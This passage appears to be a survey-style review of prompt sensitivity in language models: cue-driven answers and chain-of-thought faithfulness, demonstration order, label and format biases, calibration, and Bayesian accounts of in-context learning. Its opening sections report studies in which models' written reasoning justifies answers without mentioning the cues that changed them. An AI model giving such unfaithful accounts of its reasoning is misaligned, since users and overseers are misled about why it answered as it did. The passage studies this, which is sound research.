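In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning shows when an accidental pattern has influenced its answer. They reordered the options in the multiple-choice demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). The labels were still correct, but the rule "choose (A)" also fitted every demonstration. A model that follows this rule will get a new question wrong if the correct answer is (B).

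According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), earlier models such as GPT-3.5 did badly on tests of this kind. Cues in the prompt influenced their answers, but their written reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the cues, and could still look convincing. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what led to the answer.

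Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the always-(A) test on newer models, using five of the question sets from the original experiment. The reasoning models included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers compared them with models that had no special training in reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. They used each test question twice, once with the correct option first ($D^+$) and once with it second ($D^-$), and measured

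$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{Acc}(D^+) - \text{Acc}(D^-)$$

For example, a model that scored 85% with the correct option first and 70% with it second would have a gap of 15 points. For the questions on which a model's answer had changed with the cue, the researchers then asked GPT-4.1 whether the written reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

Always putting the correct answer first in the demonstrations affected reasoning and non-reasoning models to a similar degree, and neither kind often mentioned this pattern. Reasoning models did somewhat better when an asterisk marked the correct option in the demonstrations. The researchers could see the reasoning of Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini only indirectly, so they may have missed some mentions.

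A model may already prefer the first option, so an accuracy gap doesn't prove that it learned the pattern from the demonstrations. Balasubramanian and colleagues checked for this using questions about images, testing answer order and several other cues. They found large gaps even when the prompt had no demonstrations or had balanced ones. Demonstrations containing the pattern increased the gaps for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers, but made no statistically clear difference for the other models. These results come from 100 questions and may not apply to text.

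### How often the reasoning mentions a cue

Chua and Evans measured how often models mentioned a more visible cue in their reasoning. The demonstrations were easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option. The new question, from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, had a square next to an option that might be wrong. They examined only cases where a model changed its answer to the marked option, and counted the cue as mentioned only if the reasoning described its effect on the answer.

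Google's Gemini 2.0 reasoning model mentioned the square in 35% of the cases where its answer changed, DeepSeek-R1 in 25%, and a preview of QwQ-32B in 17%. The best model without special training in reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned it in 3%. Even the reasoning models usually didn't mention the square, so the lack of any mention of a cue doesn't show that it had no effect.

The true rates at which models mention a cue's influence may be slightly higher. Models changed 1% to 5% of their answers because of randomness or small changes in the prompt, compared with about 10% to 30% when a cue was present. Some of the changes that Chua and Evans counted would therefore have happened without the cue, so there was no influence to mention in the reasoning.

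The same three models mentioned a cue more often when it was in the question itself. When the prompt stated that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, they mentioned this in 47% to 68% of changed answers. When the prompt gave a wrongly labelled demonstration and then asked the same question again, Gemini mentioned the cue in 49% of cases, while no ordinary model did so in more than about 2%. The prompt in that test warned that some labels might be wrong, which may have made the error easier to mention.

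Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue more readily when using it seems reasonable. A marked option looks like a hint, but there is no good reason to choose an option because it came first. Their tests on photographs fit this idea. Models often wrote that they had used the background to identify a bird, but almost never that they had used a person's sex to judge hair colour. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the difference.

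Chua and Evans suggest why ordinary models mention cues so rarely. Developers often train them with a reward model, which scores whole responses according to what people prefer, and people may prefer a confident argument to an admission that the answer was based on a square. When GPT-4o was used as a substitute reward model, responses that left out the cue won 63% to 71% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. This evidence is indirect because the developers' reward models were not available.

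Chua and Evans told ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, but this did not significantly increase how often they mentioned the cues. Another approach is to reduce the cues' influence. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that training against one bias also reduced eight others.

The black-square cue had been public since March 2024, so the newer models could have learned about it in training. Chua and Evans therefore also tried a white square and got similar results. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation, though the models could still have learned about marked answers in general.

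A model's written reasoning can sometimes show that something went wrong even when the model does not mention the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues found responses in which the model argued correctly for one option and then abruptly chose the other. In the image experiments, these reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign. But they were less common with visual cues than with textual ones, and models also mentioned visual cues least.

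## Label frequency, example order and prompt format

The planted words and marked options in the last two sections are properties of single inputs. The whole prompt also has properties, such as how many demonstrations have each label, which demonstration comes last, and what punctuation separates the parts. No user would want these to decide an answer, but they can change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

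In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that the order of demonstrations can affect accuracy even when there are only two. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 a negative film review followed by a positive one, and it classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. When they swapped the two reviews, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing. With four demonstrations, changing the order could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

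### Frequent, recent and common answers

Zhao and colleagues trace this instability to three biases towards particular answers. Most of their detailed figures come from the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that most demonstrations have. It helps explain why one demonstration can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the demonstration's label. The bias also appears when a model completes factual statements such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, GPT-3 repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, though this was correct only 24.7% of the time.

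Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias toward the most frequent answer. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On the factual statements, it gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often. Recency bias may also explain why the smallest PaLM model usually gave the last demonstration's answer in Repetitive Algebra.

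Common-token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the training text. The 14 topics in DBPedia are equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only 14 names, but it suggests that label words with the same meaning may give different results.

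### Good orders do not transfer

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film-review demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, sometimes with the same model.

On some tasks, accuracy varied less for larger models. In a broader experiment that also varied which demonstrations were used, accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest GPT-3. But on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. Lu and colleagues could afford to test fewer prompts on that model, so its figures are less certain. Adding demonstrations to GPT-2 prompts raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the effect of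 order.

Recency bias does not fully explain the effect of example order, since it would make the same arrangement of labels work well for every model. Lu and colleagues compared the six ways to arrange two positive and two negative labels, and found that the best arrangement varied from model to model with no clear pattern. One order of the demonstrations gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05. This correlation may exaggerate the disagreement, because the largest model did almost equally well with every order on this task, so its ranking of them is mostly noise.

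Most of the bad orders failed in the same way, by making the model give one label to nearly everything. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without labelled data. They had the model generate new texts similar to the demonstrations, classified those texts with each order, and measured how evenly the predictions were spread:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the generated texts that received label $v$. The value is highest when every label is equally common, so the method ranks orders higher when they don't favour one label. With the largest GPT-2 model, it raised average accuracy on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. It suits tasks whose true labels are about equally common, and could choose a bad order when they are not.

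### Colons, spaces and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only the format. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats with different separators, spacing, capitalisation and option numbering. The tests covered 53 tasks and used Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. For each task, they measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats they tried.

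Across ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, but several tasks had spreads of over 70 points. In one task, the model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so with the colons, the model was consistently choosing wrong labels.

The spread between the best and worst formats can only grow as researchers try more formats, so it measures the risk of an unlucky choice better than it measures the typical effect. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats, the median spread across tasks was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively. The two models were scored with different methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

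Prompt format can also change which model appears better. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so random variation in the test questions probably doesn't explain most of them. A comparison that uses a single format may therefore favour one model by accident.

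Making small adjustments to a prompt format is a poor way to find a good one. Sclar and colleagues tested sequences of three formats, each differing from the one before by a single change. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in about a third of the sequences, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

### Calibration with an empty input

The three biases that Zhao and colleagues describe usually shift a model's probabilities in one direction for all inputs. With one prompt, GPT-3 could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but it labeled too many as positive because the probability cutoff of 0.5 was too low. Raising the cutoff to 0.68 brought its accuracy to 94%.

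Finding the best cutoff directly requires labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead proposed contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from an input with no content. The experimenter keeps the whole prompt but replaces the new input with something like "N/A" and records the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. For each real input, the experimenter then divides the label probabilities by the recorded ones and rescales them to add up to 1:

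$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid x_{\text{empty}})}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid x_{\text{empty}})}$$

Suppose that a model gives an empty input 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Before calibration, the prediction is positive. Division gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for negative, so the rescaled probability of positive is 0.86/(0.86 + 1.33) ≈ 0.39, and the prediction becomes negative. This makes sense because the review looked less positive to the model than no review at all. (Zhao and colleagues write the rescaling as a softmax, a slightly different formula that always gives the same label.)

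In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a token that marks a masked word. With four demonstrations on SST-2, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the largest model's only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On AG News, which contains news articles on four topics, the largest model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. The paper reports gains of up to 30.0 points, but its results include a gain of 37.7 on DBPedia with no demonstrations.

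Calibration didn't improve every result, and its effect depended on the choice of empty input. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when "the" was the empty input, and 79.4% with "the man." Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised GPT-2's accuracy but left large differences between example orders. Calibration also requires label probabilities, which developers don't always provide. Sclar and colleagues had to score GPT-3.5 on its written answers for this reason.

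### Calibration with words from the task

An empty input cannot reveal a bias that comes from the subject matter. For example, most medical descriptions are about people who are ill, so ordinary medical words may push a model towards "sick" whatever the description says. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, call this domain-label bias. They measured it with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a dataset of hateful and neutral tweets. The model was biased towards neither label when the input was random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the input was random words from the tweets.

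Their remedy, domain-context calibration, uses such random words in place of the empty input. It draws as many words as an average text contains, records the label probabilities, repeats this 20 times and divides by the average:

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid r_j), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar{p}(y)}$$

Here $r_j$ is one string of random words, and $M$ is 20. The method needs texts from the task but not their labels.

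The table shows average macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, on three sets of tweets about hate, irony and offensive language. Each prompt had eight demonstrations.

| Model | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, with an instruction | 47.7 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |
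| text-davinci-002, with an instruction | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because their domain-label bias is high, so users should expect smaller gains on other datasets. Contextual calibration made three of the five scores worse. With no demonstrations, it lowered GPT-J's score on the same datasets from 56.0 to 30.9. On sentiment tasks, calibrating with "N/A" left GPT-J biased towards positive labels, presumably because the model gives negative labels slightly more probability on "N/A" and dividing by those probabilities overcorrects.

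Removing a domain's preference for a label does not always improve predictions. The two classes in the hate dataset are nearly balanced, so a preference of 0.95 for "hate" is clearly a mistake. But if 95% of the texts really had that label, the preference would be useful information, and dividing by it could make the predictions worse.

### Why calibration leaves feature bias in place

Both kinds of calibration apply the same rescaling to every input. With two labels, this is easiest to see in the log-odds:

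$$\log\frac{q(1 \mid x)}{q(0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(1 \mid x_{\text{empty}})}{p(0 \mid x_{\text{empty}})}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the review $x$, so calibration moves the cutoff between the labels, from 0.5 to 0.7 in the worked example, but never changes which of two reviews gets a higher probability of being a 1.

A feature bias depends on that comparison. Suppose that, in the film and restaurant prompt, the model follows sentiment and gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9 for a favourable restaurant review and 0.2 for an unfavourable film review. To follow topic, it would have to label the restaurant review 0 and the film review 1. A cutoff of 0.7 leaves both labels unchanged, one above 0.9 makes both 0, and one below 0.2 makes both 1, so no cutoff can swap them. Domain-context calibration has the same limit because it also divides every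 review's probabilities by the same numbers.

Calibration can, however, make a feature bias easier to see. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the model would label both reviews 1 and seem to have no preference. With a cutoff of 0.7, the labels would differ and match the sentiment of each review. Si and colleagues therefore had good reason to calibrate before measuring feature bias, and the strong preferences they found, such as davinci's for sentiment over punctuation, remained after calibration.

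For a similar reason, applying the same adjustment to every input can't correct for planted triggers. A trigger raises the probability of one label only when it appears in the input, so inputs that contain it would need a different adjustment from the rest.

### Whether bare prompts cause the sensitivity

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from underspecified prompts. These prompts have no instruction and no list of allowed labels, such as a review followed by "All in all, the film was". The term does not refer here to prompts whose demonstrations fit two features. Their instruction prompts describe the task and name the labels.

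The study used ten prompts of each kind for SST-2, AG News and MMLU. The prompts were taken or adapted from earlier studies, and GPT-4o generated more where ten sufficiently different ones could not be found. The study tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and scored them both by comparing label probabilities and by looking for a label in the generated text.

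Instructions often helped. When judged by label probabilities, the base version of Llama 3.1 averaged 69.2% on SST-2 with the bare prompts and 85.4% with instructions, and its standard deviation across prompts fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On MMLU, its standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points. But for the base version of Llama 3.2, instructions lowered the SST-2 average from 82.6% to 77.6% and more than doubled the standard deviation.

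Bare prompts may be unreliable because the model is very unlikely to write the label words after them, which leaves the usual scoring method comparing tiny probabilities. On AG News, base Llama 3.1 gave "world" an average probability of 0.005% with the bare prompts and 11% with instructions. Prompts that gave the labels higher probability also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.76 depending on the model.

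Pecher and colleagues conclude that adding demonstrations is the most consistent remedy, but this is less true of base models. The table gives average accuracy on SST-2 with the bare prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts is in brackets. Accuracy is judged by label probabilities.

| Model | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 84.8 (4.0) | 95.1 (0.4) |
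| Llama 2 13B, instruction-tuned | 84.3 (5.1) | 91.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69.2 (7.3) | 75.1 (20.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 82.6 (5.1) | 56.6 (11.6) |

Demonstrations made both instruction-tuned models more accurate and less variable. They made both base models more variable and made one of them much less accurate. The base model results are closer to what Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues saw in GPT-3 and GPT-2, which were also base models.

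Another weakness of the comparison is that the instruction prompts are more alike than the bare prompts, which may explain some of the lower variation. All ten instruction prompts for SST-2 end with "Sentence:", the review and "Sentiment:", while the bare prompts end in many ways, from "my emotional reaction is" to "the film was". A fairer test would add the same instruction to each of the bare prompts.

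Pecher and colleagues also trained linear predictors on the models' hidden states, as Yuchi and colleagues did for numbers. For most of the models, predictors trained on the middle layers classified texts well whichever prompt the model was given. This shows that the models encoded sentiment. Pecher and colleagues go further and conclude that the models can do the task internally and fail only when they produce the answer. But the predictors learned from labelled examples which distinction to make, while a model given a bare prompt has to infer it, so the result doesn't show that the models had identified sentiment classification as the task.

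The experiments by Sclar and colleagues are the clearest evidence that bare prompts don't explain prompt sensitivity in general. Pecher and colleagues list them among the studies that used prompts without instructions, but each prompt began with the task's instruction and also contained one or five demonstrations. Accuracy still varied by up to 87.6 points between formats. Pecher and colleagues changed the wording of their prompts but did not test spacing, punctuation or the order of demonstrations, so their results support only the narrower claim that bare prompts make some models look more sensitive to wording than they would be with a clear instruction.

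The way researchers score answers can also exaggerate sensitivity. With the bare SST-2 prompts, base Llama 3.1 scored 4.1% accuracy when Pecher and colleagues looked for a label in its text, because it often continued writing about the film. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a similar problem with maths questions. It compares six prompt wordings on six models, including Qwen3-32B, and separately counts answers that lack the required box and answers that repeat the prompt's template. A model can lose points for either error even if its maths is correct.

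### Sensitivity in newer models

Newer and larger models are generally less sensitive, but they are still affected. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that almost all the instruction-tuned models it tested were less sensitive than their base versions, and that smaller models were more sensitive than larger ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models in the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. This was true even when the number of parameters in use was similar, so size alone does not explain the difference.

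Large, instruction-tuned models can still be sensitive to prompt wording and format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the instruction-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best. The same review cites a comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the prompts changed the models' ranking. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best in every case, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

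The sensitivity may also take new forms. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models depend less on carefully written demonstrations but can still react to phrasing, the requested output format or the tools available. The measurements here come from open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show how much a misplaced colon or reordered demonstrations would affect the leading commercial models of late 2026.

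## Why models prefer some features

Calibration can remove a model's overall preference for a label, but it doesn't explain why the model follows sentiment rather than topic. One influential explanation treats in-context learning as statistical inference. The training text contains many kinds of task, some more common than others, and the model uses the prompt to infer which one applies. On this view, a feature bias is the model's initial estimate of which task is more likely, and this estimate determines the answer when the demonstrations fit both tasks equally well.

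### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the patterns that run through documents. A short biography often gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, and a model must learn this pattern to predict the next word well. Xie and colleagues call the hidden source of such a pattern a concept. A prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" is not a normal biography, but it shares part of the pattern, so GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

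In their account, the prediction is an average over all concepts $\theta$, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

As the prompt grows, the model may put nearly all the weight on one concept and then behave as if it had learned the task. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if each demonstration adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, such as the one from "German" to "Gandhi", take away. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and that this text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple models in which each word depends on an unobserved state.

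Researchers trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. The models did better when prompts had more or longer demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, when its word transitions were random, and when the prompt used a concept missing from training. These experiments show that hidden structure in text can be enough to produce in-context learning. However, they provide little evidence about feature bias, because the five concepts were equally common and the models had no reason to prefer one.

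The proof does not cover the film and restaurant prompt either. It assumes that the new input comes from the same source as the demonstrations, but a favourable restaurant review is a kind of input that the demonstrations left out.

The account does help explain why random labels often do little harm. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the pairing of inputs and labels is only one source of evidence about the task. The inputs, the set of labels and the format also provide evidence, and random labels leave them intact. When Min and colleagues also replaced the input texts with random sentences from news articles, accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points more.

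Unfamiliar tasks are harder to explain. The same post describes an experiment in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as "animals" and vegetables as "sports", a task unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The post suggests that a model might combine familiar parts, such as a known grouping of words and a general operation for swapping labels. This is possible, but almost any new task can be described as a combination of old ones, which makes the account harder to refute.

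### Working out the odds

For two features, the account reduces to a short calculation. The odds of topic over sentiment after seeing the demonstrations $D$ are the odds beforehand, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each demonstration:

$$\frac{P(\text{topic} \mid D)}{P(\text{sentiment} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{topic})}{P(\text{sentiment})} \times \prod_{i} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{topic})}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{sentiment})}$$

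A favourable film review with the label 1 is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many of these ambiguous examples the prompt contains.

A favourable restaurant review labelled 0 fits the topic rule but not the sentiment rule. If the model allows for a share $e$ of wrong labels, this label has probability $1-e$ under the topic rule and $e$ under the sentiment rule. The example therefore multiplies the odds of the topic rule over the sentiment rule by $(1-e)/e$.

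If the odds start at 12 to 1 for sentiment and $e$ is 0.1, each disambiguating example multiplies the odds of topic by 9. After one example, sentiment is still slightly ahead, at 12 to 9. After two, topic is ahead at 81 to 12, or 6.75 to 1. The table compares these odds with those for a much higher error rate.

| Disambiguating examples | Odds if $e = 0.1$ | Odds if $e = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 1 for sentiment | 12 to 1 for sentiment |
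| 1 | 1.3 to 1 for sentiment | 9.8 to 1 for sentiment |
| 2 | 6.75 to 1 for topic | 8.0 to 1 for sentiment |
| 8 | 3.6 million to 1 for topic | 2.4 to 1 for sentiment |

The starting odds are hypothetical. They resemble text-davinci-002's split between sentiment and topic, but h-accuracy does not measure a model's odds. A model that gave sentiment only 2 to 1 odds, and identified both features without error, would choose the sentiment label every time and score 100%. A lower score means the model's preference varied from one review to another or it misidentified a feature in some of them.

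The calculation also leaves out any evidence in the inputs. Four strongly worded reviews might be more typical of a sentiment exercise than a topic exercise. In that case, even an example whose label fits both rules would slightly favour sentiment, and more such examples could strengthen the bias.

### Preferences that survive contrary examples

With an error rate of 0.1, eight disambiguating examples should overturn any preference weaker than about 43 million to 1. Yet Si and colleagues found that eight such examples in a prompt of 16 often failed to overturn a strong preference. For instance, text-davinci-002 kept following sentiment when the examples favored features such as punctuation, though it did switch when they favored topic.

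This could fit the Bayesian account if the model treats labels as very unreliable. A 12 to 1 preference would survive eight disambiguating examples only if $e$ were above about 0.42, which would make the labels little better than coin flips. With an error rate that high, the model would switch to topic only if its preference for sentiment over topic was weaker than its preference for sentiment over punctuation.

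But a good Bayesian learner would also use the prompt to estimate how reliable the labels are. Here, the intended feature predicted all 16 labels correctly, while the other feature predicted only eight. If the learner initially treated all error rates from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely, the demonstrations would favour the intended feature by about 25,700 to 1. Only an extreme initial preference for the other feature could outweigh this evidence, so unreliable labels are not a very convincing explanation unless the model assumes a fixed error rate.

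*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers another possibility, which is that each further example counts for less than the one before. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's internal states, its equation for the log-odds of a concept after $N$ examples is

$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the log of the starting odds, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose force. With $\alpha = 0$, every example adds the same amount, as in the table above. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that the first example still multiplies the odds by 9. Overturning a preference of 1,000 to 1 then takes ten examples, whereas it would take four if they all counted equally. Eight would not be enough.

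The paper fitted this kind of curve to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, including on the task with flipped sentiment labels, and reports a close match, which makes diminishing evidence a realistic option. However, the equation describes the discount without explaining it, and it fits the model's average behaviour better than its individual answers. The main experiments also set a persona against the model's default behaviour, and only the flipped-label task set a new label meaning against the usual one, so neither tested two competing features that fit the same labels.

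The failure could also come from task recognition, with the model doing a familiar task whatever the labels show.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding disambiguating examples one at a time and recording the log-odds of the two labels. If the model treats labels as unreliable to a fixed degree, the log-odds should change slowly and linearly. If each additional example counts for less, they should change quickly at first and then level off. If the model has matched the prompt to a familiar task, they should stay roughly flat, perhaps until something in the prompt leads it to match a different one.

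Ambiguous examples could provide a further test. A learner that estimates label reliability from the prompt would infer from them that the labels are consistent, and so give more weight to any later disambiguating example. Under the same assumption about error rates as before, one disambiguating example shifts the odds by 3 to 1 on its own and by 16 to 1 after fifteen ambiguous ones. A learner that assumes a fixed error rate would respond equally in both cases.

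### Whether the models are consistent Bayesians

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the account more directly. They used data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of the same biased coin. After $n$ flips, a Bayesian learner should give the same probability to heads on the next flip as on any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

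The flips a model generates itself contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change its predictions. This is called the martingale property. To test it, the researchers had each model continue the sequence many times and checked whether its predictions drifted.

The tests covered two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 included in some of them. Given a sequence of 50 coin flips, most models passed when they continued it for 25 more, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models continued for 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with invented patient records written in words.

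Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more flips. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian learner would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is a reasonable rejection of the strict claim that a model treats a list of examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter. The effect of demonstration order on GPT-3's accuracy is also evidence against that claim. But order effects alone don't refute the less strict account by Xie and colleagues. Their models learn from documents in which order matters, and an accurate model of such documents could also be somewhat sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. One of their small transformers showed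 differences of 10 to 40 points between orders of the same four examples.

Other evidence is more favourable to the Bayesian account. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function they had not seen in training. For feature bias, the most useful part of the account may be its distinction between a model's starting preference and the evidence in the prompt. That distinction can help even if models combine the two imperfectly.

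### Possible origins of the preference

In the Bayesian account, a model starts with a preference, but the account does not explain where that preference comes from. Si and colleagues reached no conclusion about how the feature biases they measured arise from pretraining. There are at least three possible explanations, and the evidence for each is indirect.

The most obvious explanation is how often a task occurs in the training text. The web contains many reviews with ratings attached, and probably very few lists of reviews sorted by their final punctuation mark. That would fit both GPT-3 models' strong preference for sentiment over punctuation. Frequency does affect how well models do a task. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, GPT-J did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in its training data. Song and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 decoded ciphers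 that shift each letter along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts and under 3% for all the others.

These results measure accuracy on one task, not which of two tasks a model chooses, so extending them to feature bias is conjecture. A direct test would be to count how often sentiment, topic and other kinds of labels appear in a model's training text, then check whether the counts predict its h-accuracies. This is possible only for models whose training data is public.

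Another possible cause is instruction tuning, which Si and colleagues suggested as a reason for the differences between davinci and text-davinci-002. However, the two models scored almost the same on toxicity, so the extra training did not strengthen the preference for every standard task feature. Song and colleagues report the related idea that models pick up accidental correlations from the instructions in their tuning data, but note that there is still little research on it.

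The third possibility is that a model prefers whichever feature is easier to read from its internal states. Si and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that models tend to generalise from features that are more "extractable" in this sense. They add that extending the idea to in-context learning is not straightforward. Extractability could explain why davinci followed genre instead of entailment, because a few words are usually enough to distinguish a government report from a novel. It explains the sentiment results less well, unless a final exclamation mark is unexpectedly hard to extract. Researchers could test how extractable each feature is by training a linear predictor for it on the model's hidden states, though a model may not use a feature that is easy to extract.

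The three candidate explanations are compatible. If a task is common in the training data, a model is more likely to represent the relevant feature clearly, and instruction tuning could make that representation clearer still. Their effects are therefore hard to separate in finished commercial models, so controlled training experiments on small models are more informative.

### Copying earlier labels

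In a transformer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head raises the probability of "Curie". Researchers have linked these heads to in-context learning.

In a few-shot prompt, the last token before the answer usually belongs to "Label:", which also appears before every earlier label. An attention head that matched only this token would copy earlier labels regardless of the new review. This might contribute to the majority-label and recency biases that Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-3. If a planted sentence such as "This is a shortcut." appeared again in the new review, a head that matched a longer stretch of text could copy the label that followed it earlier. Both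 explanations are conjectures, since the experiments measured only the models' outputs.

Exact copying cannot explain why a model prefers sentiment over topic, because a new review shares few distinctive words with the demonstrations. The model has to compare meanings instead. The label tokens are one place where it could combine a review's meaning with its class, since a label is the first position from which the model can attend to both. The order of the prompt makes this possible, but it does not show that a model stores the link there, or which feature of the review it would store.

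### Training a transformer to ignore a background

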